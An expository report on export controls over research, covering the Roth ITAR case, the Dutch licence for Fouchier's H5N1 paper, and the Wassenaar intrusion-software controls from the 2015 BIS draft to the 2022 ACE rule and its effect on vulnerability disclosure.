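On appeal, Roth mainly disputed the second question in the procedure, whether the list covered his information. He argued that it did not because the project would test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first, and he had left before anyone put them on any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument because the final goal was a military drone, and the rules covered information required for design and development as well as for the finished weapon.

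Roth also argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that they needed to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The jury instructions allowed a defence of honest mistake, including a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal. That defence was difficult for Roth to make after Witherspoon's warning and the subcontract he had signed.

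The court did not rule on the fundamental research exclusion, but the exclusion would not have helped Roth. Anyone could discuss the paper he and Sherman had published on how plasma devices affect airflow, but the new test data came from a company's weapons contract that restricted who could see them. The funding source was not decisive by itself. The money came from the Pentagon's "6.2" budget for applied research, and Roth knew that this implied export controls. However, Ashton Carter's 2010 memorandum treats such work on a university campus as normally fundamental. If the Air Force had given the university an unrestricted grant to study plasma and airflow, the same two students could probably have worked on it legally.

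*Roth* is better evidence about contracts than about foreign students in general, though people sometimes cite it as a warning about the latter. It is also weak evidence on restraints on papers, since prosecutors did not charge Roth with publishing anything and the case arose under the arms-export law. It matters most to AI researchers who accept military development contracts. For example, a group that builds navigation software for an armed drone could not escape the controls by testing the software on a toy aircraft first.

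### A Dutch licence for a bird flu manuscript

The Dutch government required an export licence for a scientific paper. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but had not spread readily between people. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts what followed.

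Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*. The US government's biosecurity advisers first wanted some details of the method removed, but in March 2012 a majority accepted publication of a revised version. Many Dutch officials wanted to prevent publication and found that export control was their only legal tool. In a letter to parliament that month, the Dutch government said that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export licence. The government would weigh the health and safety risks of any application, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

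Fouchier considered sending the paper without permission, which could have brought up to six years in prison. His team applied for an export licence in April 2012, though he maintained that the work was exempt and that requiring a licence amounted to censorship, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus then went to court over whether the government had been entitled to require a licence.

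This dispute concerned the first question, but under a different test from the American one. The EU's dual-use rules exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". They define basic scientific research, without reference to freedom to publish, as work undertaken mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

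In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The court also held that judges should read exceptions to the controls strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

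The last point is reasonable, since an exemption that anyone could claim by assertion would exempt everything. The first point is harder to defend, because nearly every experiment has a practical goal in the sense of trying to make something happen. Fouchier's team could have made the virus airborne to learn which mutations matter, which sounds like basic research, or to prepare vaccines, which does not. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had offered both kinds of explanation at different times. He wondered whether purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences.

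An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling in mid-2015 on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had nothing left to complain about because it had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence.

The government considered its position vindicated, although the annulment had removed the judgment in its favour. Van der Bruggen said that scientists and their lawyers commonly believed they still had to ask for a licence. Few researchers would volunteer to bring the question to court, because they must either refuse to apply or apply and be turned down, and then perhaps wait years before publishing.

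The case also left practical questions open. Publishing in a Dutch journal would not formally send the information outside the EU, but readers elsewhere could see it online within minutes. Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta without a licence, and later stopped discussing the disputed details. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent commission to advise scientists on such problems. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

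The EAR has a provision for manuscripts sent to journals, which would have covered Fouchier's. The European exemption for public information has no clear equivalent, so a paper can need a licence before it is published even though it needs none afterwards. Even an author who is certain to publish has to rely on the research being basic.

Much machine learning research would have difficulty qualifying as basic scientific research on the Haarlem court's reading. A cheaper training method, for example, would not qualify because it has an obvious practical aim. European researchers can still send a paper on such a method to an American journal without a licence, because the EU's common control list has no entry for general-purpose training methods.

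## How the 2013 intrusion-software definition caught security research

Control lists cover methods of breaking into computers but not general methods of training AI models. To keep commercial spyware away from repressive governments, the Wassenaar states agreed in December 2013 to control products and knowledge connected with "intrusion software". But they defined the software by what it does inside a computer, and researchers who look for security flaws write programs that do the same things.

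### What Britain and France wanted to stop

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology. Such human-rights concerns led France and Britain to propose new Wassenaar controls, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015). Collin Anderson, a computer scientist, submitted the comments jointly with five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group.

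One of the products the drafters had in mind was FinFisher. Its parent company told secret police agencies that it could use lapses in software-update procedures to install spyware on a target's computer unnoticed. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy website, that they meant to curb sales of such systems. They did not mean to control the exploits that researchers use legitimately. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.)

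The trade continued after 2013. In July 2015, leaked documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed that its clients included Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

The Wassenaar states also added an entry for systems that monitor the internet traffic of large populations. It covers only products that perform every function on a list, and it caused much less trouble. Several of the groups behind the joint comments had warned US officials in 2014 that the intrusion-software text lacked this precision and might stifle security research.

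The drafters may not have heard such warnings in time. Cheri McGuire, a vice president of the security company Symantec, told Congress that her company knew of no consultation with the US cybersecurity industry while the control was being developed (McGuire 2016, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*).

### The definition and its two layers

Software has to pass two tests to count as intrusion software. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures". Second, it must do at least one of the following:

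- (a) extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or modify system or user data
- (b) modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that it can run instructions from outside.

BIS copied this definition into its draft rule, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), along with notes on the terms. Monitoring tools include antivirus software and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as address space layout randomisation, which places parts of a program unpredictably in memory so that an attacker cannot easily find them. Data execution prevention, another example, stops a computer from running stored data as code.

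The definition's notes exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. Otherwise the definition is purely technical and applies regardless of who uses the software or whether the computer's owner has agreed to its use.

Intrusion software is not itself on the control list. The definition serves only to identify other things, which the main entries, in their US numbering, describe as follows:

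- 4A005 covers equipment specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software.
- 4D004 covers software specially designed for the same purposes.
- 4E001.c covers technology required for the development of intrusion software.

The two layers make sense for a spyware company. The program hidden on a victim's phone is intrusion software and needs no licence. The console that a police officer uses to build that program, send it and read what it collects falls under 4D004. A government can't do much with the hidden program alone, so requiring a licence for the console gives export officials a chance to stop the sale.

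The design was also meant to protect travellers and researchers. If intrusion software itself had needed a licence, people could have broken the law by taking infected laptops abroad, and researchers could have broken it by exchanging malware samples.

Technology entries on the list usually support a listed product, but 4E001.c does not. The list controls the knowledge of how to make intrusion software but not the software itself. Access Now, a digital-rights group, attributes some of the confusion about these controls to the fact that intrusion software is defined separately from the items they cover.

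### A flaw in a document viewer

Suppose BIS had adopted its 2015 draft, and a researcher at a Boston security company then found a flaw in a German company's document viewer. Her employer kept its methods confidential, so the exclusions for published and fundamental research would not have applied.

She first writes a proof of concept, a small file that demonstrates the flaw. Opening it in the viewer launches the Windows calculator, which harms nobody. But the file defeats the computer's countermeasures and makes the viewer run external instructions, so it is intrusion software under paragraph (b). She can still email it to Germany without a licence, because no entry covers intrusion software itself.

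BIS tried to keep some proofs of concept out of the definition. In answers to common questions, it said that software which "only leaves evidence of a successful security breach" would not count. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, replied in a comment to BIS that this makes no sense, because a program can leave such evidence only by departing from its normal path and following someone else's instructions, so nearly every traditional proof of concept on Windows or Linux meets the definition (Bratus 2015). The classification matters even though the proof of concept itself can be exported freely, because the status of the tools and explanations behind it depends on whether it meets the definition.

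The researcher then writes a bug report to go with the file. She can describe where the flaw is and what causes it, which BIS said would not need a licence. She can also explain how she found it. But an explanation of how to get past the countermeasures reliably is probably technology for developing intrusion software, which 4E001.c covers. BIS confirmed that such information could need a licence even when the exploit it accompanied did not.

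The "required" test does not help her much, because the new trick is the part of the exploit peculiarly responsible for its function, and it is also what the German company most needs to understand. Unlike the chip entry, 4E001.c has no performance threshold, so the same test applies to a student's simple exploit and a spyware company's best one.

Bratus thinks it would often go badly if the company worked from the file alone. A company that doesn't understand the general mechanism may release a patch that stops the proof of concept but leaves the underlying flaw. He points to a public vulnerability database in which some companies first rated a flaw as minor, then raised the rating in stages to critical as the researcher sent more details.

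Next, the researcher wants to send her company's penetration-testing framework to a customer in France. Penetration testing is a mock attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems, and a framework combines exploits with the software to launch and control them. The framework is specially designed for the "operation or delivery" of intrusion software, so 4D004 covers it. On the US side this was deliberate, since BIS named penetration-testing products as an example of what the new entries included.

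Bratus thought the rule would control tools that are free to download, including Metasploit, but BIS treats published software as outside the EAR. That exclusion did not cover the commercial editions.

Finally, an Indian colleague in Boston asks the researcher in a meeting what caused the flaw. She can answer that without a licence. He then asks how she got past the address randomisation. If he is not a US permanent resident, answering would release technology controlled under 4E001.c, which counts as a deemed export to India, so she would need a licence first.

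### Other tools near the line

Security companies and researchers raised many other examples with BIS. Some of its answers are clear, but in several cases it did not fully address the critics' arguments about the wording.

| Tool | BIS's view | Critics' argument |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox for running captured malware safely | BIS knew of no defensive products that the rule would catch besides penetration-testing tools | The sandbox is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software (Bratus) |
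| Antivirus software | Not controlled, because it is a monitoring tool | It shares functions and techniques with the controlled tools (McGuire) |
| A tool for patching software that its maker no longer supports | Ordinary automatic updaters are not controlled | An outsider's patch has to defeat the program's protections, and the tool delivers it (Bratus) |
| A kit of exploits | Controlled if specially designed to generate intrusion software | The kit may just be a collection of exploits that are free individually (Bratus) |
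| A debugger sold for writing exploits | General-purpose development tools are not controlled | The tool seems peculiarly responsible for generating intrusion software (Anderson) |

The drafters put their exclusions, such as the one for debuggers, in the wrong place. The notes exclude debuggers from the definition of intrusion software, but intrusion software itself was never controlled. The entries that impose controls have no such exclusion. A company could therefore accept that its debugger isn't intrusion software and still worry that it is controlled as a tool for generating intrusion software.

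The phrase "specially designed" is also harder to apply to software than to machinery. Just Security asked when a line of code is specially designed to install intrusion software rather than any other program. The instruction to install FinFisher may differ from the instruction to install a word processor only in the file name.

Bratus, Locasto and Shubina criticised the two-step structure in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (2014), ten months before BIS published its draft.

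### The American proposal of May 2015

BIS normally writes Wassenaar changes straight into the US control list. This time it published a draft on 20 May 2015 and asked for comments, because it worried the controls might be too broad. Export Law Blog reported that an assistant secretary of commerce later called this an "unprecedented step" in testimony.

The draft required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. BIS said the covered technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices", which is the everyday work of many security companies.

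BIS would have looked favourably on applications to supply three groups:

- US companies and their subsidiaries, except in certain countries
- established commercial partners in a list of friendly countries
- the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

It would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account, but would normally have refused a licence for any item that could "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities".

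BIS did not define "zero-day exploit" or "rootkit". A zero-day exploit usually takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. A rootkit alters an operating system so that software can run hidden from the user. BIS said it presumed that products with these features were "offensive by design" and expected few license applications for them.

Security companies were alarmed because both features are common in defensive work. McGuire testified that most of the flaws found in penetration tests are zero-days, and that Symantec's own products hook into the operating system much as a rootkit does. Bratus added that in computer science, "zero-day" can simply mean that a result is new and therefore worth publishing.

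Anderson and the groups thought BIS was trying to identify the expensive, ready-made exploits that brokers supply to spyware companies. But researchers often release a newly discovered exploit as a module for a penetration-testing framework, and brokers package theirs as modules too. It is very hard to build a framework that accepts new modules but rejects zero-day exploits.

Some of the draft's breadth came from BIS rather than from Wassenaar. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software sold to the general public, and it applied to the new entries. BIS usually implements this note through the mass-market part of licence exception TSU, but the draft made the new software ineligible. It also removed an exception for encryption products that many security tools had relied on. Apart from some exports for the US government, almost no exceptions remained. BIS said it expected to issue broad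 licences instead.

There was no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies, gave Bratus an example. An American company has bought a penetration-testing tool called Canvas, and an administrator at its foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters can apply for a licence and wait while attackers exploit the flaw, or it can run the test from the United States. The remote test would probably require loosening some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in, and it may need a licence anyway.

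Deemed exports were not exempt either. BIS confirmed that giving the controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals in the United States would require a licence. Four members of Congress pointed out that EU countries had not applied such a rule when they adopted the same controls.

BIS said in the draft that it did not know what the rule's impact would be, and it asked companies how many licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

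### What the commenters told BIS

The comment period closed on 20 July. BIS received 264 comments according to the Federal Register, or about 300 according to McGuire, who said that nearly all of them objected strongly. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes the reaction as a vocal protest that crossed national borders.

Google said it would need thousands of export licences, and perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a Chrome security team member at the company, explained that the rule could cover emails, code reviews, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations. They also disagreed with BIS's assurance that information about the causes of a flaw would not be controlled. Bratus explained that if nobody else knows about a flaw, understanding its cause may be most of what someone needs to exploit it, much as knowing the quadratic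 formula lets a student solve quadratic equations.

The networking equipment maker Cisco supported the aim of limiting trade in "weaponized software" but said it needed the tools and techniques that attackers use to test its own defences. Its director of global government affairs, Eric Wenger, added that the people who secure complex networks cannot all be in one country, as Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad* reported. Synack, which works with researchers in 35 countries, said the deemed-export rule would make its business untenable, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

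The four members of Congress were Jim Langevin, Michael McCaul, David Schweikert and Ted Lieu, two from each party. In excerpts printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*, they said that researchers often send bug reports to an anonymous address set up by a company, so they cannot know the reader's nationality. A report sent from Boston to a company in Texas could become a deemed export when a foreign engineer opened it.

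In a separate comment on the law, *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015), EFF argued that the rule would be an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech and was too vague to carry criminal penalties. The vagueness argument seems stronger. BIS had needed to answer 32 questions about its own draft, and EFF noted that even experts were confused. For the prior restraint argument, EFF quoted the 1999 *Bernstein* opinion, which the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn.

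EFF also complained that BIS had repeated the Wassenaar wording without explaining what it wanted to control. EFF wrote that researchers would rather have a clear rule they disliked than a confusing one whose aims they might support.

### The same information for a different buyer

The most damaging criticism came from people who wanted controls on spyware. Anderson and the groups examined emails between Hacking Team and the brokers who sold it exploits. The brokers sent working code and a document explaining the flaw, which is much the same material that a responsible researcher sends to a software company.

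The two transactions differ in who receives the information and what the recipient has agreed to do with it, which no description of the code can capture. Anderson and the groups therefore asked BIS to limit the technology control to transfers for government users and for military or police purposes. They wanted officials to consider a product's marketing and customers as well as its technical features, since spyware companies advertise to intelligence agencies and exhibit at their trade fairs.

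McGuire agreed that the user's intent was the real issue. She testified that the State Department, which led the US negotiations at Wassenaar, had repeatedly told the industry that intent was not up for debate.

A rule about buyers would also have caused problems, because some governments run emergency response teams that help companies fix security flaws, and a ban on telling governments about exploits would hurt that work too. But an intelligence agency might be able to demand what such a team knows. Anderson and the groups concluded that BIS would have to consider the intended use as well as the user.

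Christopher Soghoian, the principal technologist of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the draft was too narrow in one respect. He wrote in a personal capacity that BIS should also control the exploits that companies such as VUPEN, a French broker, sell to governments for surveillance. Under the two-layer design, VUPEN's exploit could be exported without a licence, while the explanation in a researcher's bug report might need one. Anderson and the groups also noted that a skilled buyer can often work out the technique from the exploit, so controlling only the explanation might not achieve much.

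Rapid7, which makes Metasploit, asked BIS to list features that discourage misuse and to relax the rules for products that had them. The commercial editions of Metasploit had such features and used only publicly known attack methods.

Commenters disagreed about whether BIS could solve these problems on its own. Google said that only a change to the Wassenaar text would fix the scope of the controls. Anderson and the groups believed that exceptions and a better licensing policy could solve the problems under the existing text.

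### Why the exemption for publication was not enough

BIS answered many of the complaints by pointing to the usual exclusion for published information, which covered talks at open conferences and technical data that a researcher sent to a software company with the understanding that it would become public. Anyone who planned to publish everything eventually had little reason to worry about 4E001.c.

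However, researchers usually report a serious flaw privately and give the company time to fix it, because publishing first would alert criminals while computers were still exposed. Tom Cross, who had advised on export compliance at a security company later bought by IBM, told BIS that detailed technical information in these reports often never becomes public, even after the fix. He added that this was the information BIS said it would control.

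Industrial control systems are a good example because a power company may use the same equipment for twenty years and be unable to replace it quickly when someone finds a flaw. The manufacturer needs to know exactly how an attack works, but neither it nor the power company wants the method published. Under BIS's answer, a report to the manufacturer could need a licence because the researcher, as a precaution, did not intend to publish it.

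Academic researchers had a related problem with non-disclosure agreements. Bratus's group had to sign one to study "smart grid" devices, which are used in electricity networks. The exemption for publication did not cover the details that the agreement kept confidential. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and the group might have needed a licence to discuss those details with them.

The exemption also did not cover the paid training courses that speakers give at security conferences. These courses can last several days and go into much more detail than a public talk on the same subject, which lasts about an hour. The organisers don't usually publish the course materials. Bratus warned that trainers could be prosecuted for teaching foreign students things they had only summarised on stage.

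The researcher in Boston could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing her whole technique online, but then criminals could have read it as soon as the German company could. Google proposed a more sensible solution, a standing exception for anyone who reports controlled information to a manufacturer to get a flaw fixed.

### Predicted and documented harm

Most of the harms described in the comments were predictions about a US rule that never took effect in its 2015 form, so nobody can check Google's estimate of the licences it would need or Synack's fears for its business. The companies also had an interest in avoiding paperwork. Human-rights organisations reached similar conclusions about the text, and their view is stronger evidence because they had welcomed controls on spyware.

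Some evidence comes from countries that adopted the Wassenaar controls sooner. In September 2015 Dragos Ruiu, who organises security conferences, announced that Hewlett-Packard (HP) would not take part in that November's Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording and said that HP's lawyers were worried about how Japan had implemented it.

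The contest was hard to fit into export licensing. Competitors broke into phones in front of the organisers. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws, then bought the winning techniques and passed them at once to the phone and software makers. The researchers, sponsor and manufacturers could all be from different countries. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager for threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company saw no clear way to get licences quickly enough for the contest. HP gave the same reason in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

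Reports said HP had spent more than $1 million on legal advice about Wassenaar. Ruiu insisted the figure was "not a joke", but Timpe would not confirm it. She said HP withdrew because of business and legal risk, so the withdrawal does not prove that Japan would have refused a licence. HP still planned to take part in the Vancouver contest the following spring, partly because Canada's version of the controls was much clearer. Whether companies could work with the Wassenaar text could therefore depend on how each country implemented it.

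The damage to the contest was limited. Ruiu said it would go ahead without HP and looked for new sponsors. By 2017 the Zero Day Initiative was running the contest in Tokyo again, according to its *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017).

In the other documented case, the ethics board at the University of Northumbria in England censored a dissertation by a student, Grant Wilcox, because it thought the work might fall within the Wassenaar definitions. EFF believed that the controls did not require this, and Wilcox was probably free to publish the material the board removed. But an ethics board has little reason to take chances on a student's behalf. EFF wrote that there were many such cases but named no others.

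## How the intrusion-software controls were repaired

BIS never adopted its 2015 draft rule. US diplomats renegotiated the Wassenaar text it was based on, and a new US rule took effect in March 2022.

### From a second draft to a renegotiation

The Commerce Department at first planned to fix the problem domestically. In July 2015, soon after the comment period closed, a spokesperson said the department would probably publish a second draft of the rule but had no timetable, according to Infowarrior's *Commerce to rewrite anti-hacking export rules*.

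Jim Langevin and 124 other members of the House wrote to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, about the controls. At a House hearing on 12 January 2016, Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said that his department had not decided how to respond to the comments (Hall 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). A White House official then promised that Commerce would take another round of comments before issuing a final rule. Langevin made the promise public in February and said the problem might lie in the Wassenaar wording, which the United States could not change by redrafting its own rule (Abdollah 2016, *US to rework arms control rule on exporting hacker tools*).

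The administration soon came to the same view. On 29 February, Congressman Langevin told the House that it had decided to renegotiate (Langevin 2016, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*). The next day, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to companies and trade associations that the United States had proposed deleting the control on technology for developing intrusion software, the entry that threatened bug reports. EFF said in *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?* that it had urged officials to go further and have the intrusion-software controls eliminated altogether.

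### Two rounds of negotiation

Two security practitioners advised the US delegation. Katie Moussouris ran Luta Security, a company that specialises in vulnerability disclosure, and Iain Mulholland was a chief technology officer for security at the software company VMware. From June 2016 they attended the technical working group meetings and helped delegates understand how particular wording would affect people who defend networks. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that neither represented a US government department.

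Any change needed the agreement of all 41 member states. In December 2016 they accepted a small edit to the equipment and software entries but left the technology entry unchanged. In a statement from his office, *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*, Congressman Jim Langevin said he was "deeply disappointed". He called the edit needed but insufficient, and hoped the incoming Trump administration would keep negotiating and hold off on a US rule in the meantime.

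In 2016 the United States asked for the technology entry to be deleted from the Wassenaar control list, and lawmakers from both parties urged it to keep negotiating. At the December 2017 plenary, the members kept the entry but agreed on exclusions for security work, as Hinck (2018) describes in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*.

### The old and new wording

The table compares the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (14) 2* (2015) with the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022).

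| Subject | Old wording | New wording | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software that work with intrusion software | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" | 2016 |
| Software updates | No exclusion | Excludes software "specially designed and limited to" providing certain authorised updates | 2017 |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | No exclusion | Does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" | 2017 |

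BIS dates all three changes to 2017. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), which covers the 2016 plenary, lists the edit to the equipment and software entries. Langevin's statement confirms that the edit concerned "command and control".

The negotiators revised the entries that impose controls, where the 2013 drafters had failed to put their exclusions. They left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, so a researcher's harmless proof of concept still meets it.

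The old phrase "communication with" was bad for defenders because Bratus could argue that it made the entry cover malware sandboxes. That argument is much weaker under the new text, since a sandbox observes malware but does not usually direct it. The new text still covers the console a police officer uses to run spyware on a suspect's phone, because the console's whole purpose is to command the spyware.

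The edit did not exempt penetration-testing frameworks, which also command the exploits they launch. It kept the word "generation" too, so a company that sells a debugger for writing exploits has nearly as much reason to worry as it did in 2013.

The exclusion for updates has two conditions. The update must run only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and the updated software must not itself be intrusion software or a tool for controlling it. An ordinary patching tool therefore qualifies, but FinFisher's method of secretly installing spyware through a computer's update procedures meets neither condition.

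The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is the most important one for bug reports. It covers identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. The exclusion for cyber incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

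Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. Anderson and the human-rights groups had asked for something close to this in 2015, when the State Department was still refusing to discuss intent. The negotiators kept a technical description of what is controlled and based the exemptions on intent.

A second note preserves national authorities' right to check that people who use the exclusions qualify for them. BIS later said it did not intend the note to create additional compliance work.

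### Eight years to a working American rule

BIS published its new rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), on 21 October 2021. The rule added the amended entries to the Commerce Control List and created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports of the listed items without an application. BIS postponed the start date from January to 7 March 2022 and revised the exception in May 2022.

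The Wassenaar states had agreed on the controls in December 2013, so a working US rule took eight years and three months. The renegotiation took less than two of those years. After the December 2017 amendments, BIS took almost four more years to publish the rule, which came into effect four and a half months later.

Other countries adopted the controls earlier, in their original wording. According to Hinck, the EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, and Moussouris wrote in 2017 that every other Wassenaar member had already adopted the controls. American researchers avoided the original wording because their government was slower to act.

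### One bug report under the new rule

The Boston researcher who found a flaw in a German company's document viewer wants to send the company her exploit and a full explanation of how it gets past the computer's protections. Neither she nor the company intends to publish the method.

The method will stay private, so the exclusion for published information does not help her. Next she checks the control list. The exploit is intrusion software, which still has no entry of its own, so it is EAR99. Her explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, which entry 4E001.c would normally cover. But the German company is responsible for fixing the viewer and she is writing to get it fixed, so this is vulnerability disclosure and the entry does not apply. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) answers almost exactly this question and confirms that the researcher needs no authorisation.

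She has not used ACE at all so far. She needs it if the company also asks for the unpublished program she built to launch and direct the exploit. That program falls under 4D004, and the exclusion in the technology entry does not extend to software. We can assume it has no encryption features, which could put it under a different entry. She then works through the restrictions in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*:

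1. Is the destination under a US embargo or on the list of state supporters of terrorism? Germany is not.
2. Is the recipient part of a government, or acting for one, in "Country Group D"? This group contains countries that worry US officials on grounds such as national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. The recipient is a private company, and Germany is not in the group.
3. Is the recipient a private party in subgroup D:1 or D:5, which cover national-security concerns and US arms embargoes? It is not.
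4. Does she know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the program on a system without its owner's permission? She does not.

She can send the program without applying for a licence.

If the viewer's maker were a private company in Shanghai, the third answer would be yes, because China is in D:1. ACE would still cover the program, because that restriction has an exception for vulnerability disclosure. Without a disclosure or an incident to respond to, she would probably need a licence, unless the recipient were a bank, an insurer, a hospital, a subsidiary of a US company or another favoured recipient.

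If a Chinese government agency wanted to fix its own software, the researcher would need a licence to send it the program, because ACE generally does not cover exports to governments in Group D, even for vulnerability disclosure. It is less clear whether she would need one for her written explanation. The 2021 rule says that the exclusion in the technology entry applies "regardless of the type of end user", but a BIS FAQ answer says that exports to these governments need a licence even for disclosure. The two are consistent if the answer concerns only items that are still controlled after the exclusion. That is probably the right reading, but a researcher who read only the answer could easily conclude that she must not explain the flaw without a licence.

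Under the 2015 draft, she would have needed a licence to explain to her Indian colleague in Boston how she got past the address randomisation. Under the rule, the exclusion for disclosure does not apply if he has no part in fixing the flaw, but she can still tell him without a licence because ACE covers deemed exports to most foreign nationals, including private individuals from D:1 countries. She would still need a licence to explain it to an Iranian colleague.

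### Where the new rule still causes work

Several of the problems that companies raised in 2015 no longer arise. An American company can send a testing tool to its own foreign subsidiary under ACE, unless the subsidiary is in an embargoed country. It can also run the tool on the subsidiary's network from a server in the United States, which BIS does not consider an export. BIS counts the organisers of bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, among those who may coordinate remediation. The sponsor of a contest like the one HP left in 2015 would probably count too, since it passes each winning technique to the manufacturer.

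The rules for training are less simple. BIS exempts catalogue courses open to the public, and the exclusions cover much training in how to find and fix flaws. But suppose an American expert agrees to train the security staff of a partner company in a D:1 country, then learns that a few government officials and their technical consultants will also attend. BIS says the expert can teach the company's staff under ACE, but needs a licence for the officials and consultants to attend if they may receive controlled material.

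General research between colleagues abroad can also fall outside the exclusions, such as when two researchers swap unpublished exploit methods to improve their skills rather than to resolve a particular vulnerability. ACE may still cover the exchange, depending on where the recipient is and whether they work for a government. The fundamental research exclusion applies if the researchers intend to publish.

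BIS received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with nearly 300 on the 2015 draft. Some commenters asked BIS to widen the definitions of disclosure and incident response. BIS refused in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), saying that much of what they had in mind, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming a vulnerable product, was never controlled. One company asked BIS to drop the restriction on people acting for a government, warning that exporters would have to check the affiliations of foreign researchers before talking to them. BIS acknowledged that they sometimes would, but kept the restriction because it considered the burden justified to keep the items from Group D governments.

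BIS did accept that "government end user" was vague, and added a list of examples. It also copied ACE's ban on knowing misuse into the licence exception for encryption. Many commercial penetration-testing products contain encryption and fall under the encryption entries instead of the intrusion-software ones, so a seller could otherwise have avoided the ban by adding encryption to a product.

The law firm DLA Piper objected that ACE is "highly fact-specific", which limits it to "a narrow subset of export transactions" (DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021)). The researcher's four checks illustrate that ACE does depend on the facts of each export, but "a narrow subset" seems too strong, because a private buyer in most countries passes all four. The checks are mainly a burden for people who deal with strangers and cannot easily tell who employs them.

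### What happened to the spyware companies

The American rule could do little about the companies that Britain and France had in mind in 2013, because those companies exported from outside the United States. European governments had the listed controls from 2015 but seem to have seldom used them to refuse exports. In 2017 the Dutch news site De Correspondent reported that EU states had approved 317 export licences for surveillance technology in the preceding years and refused 14, or about 4 per cent. The count excluded several governments that gave no figures, and it included products other than intrusion software, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls.

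Licence statistics are not enough to judge the effect of the controls, because they omit which sales companies abandoned and what the buyers did next. A company that expects a refusal may never apply, and officials can discourage a sale informally, so a low refusal rate does not prove that the controls failed. A high approval rate also leaves open whether the sales were harmless.

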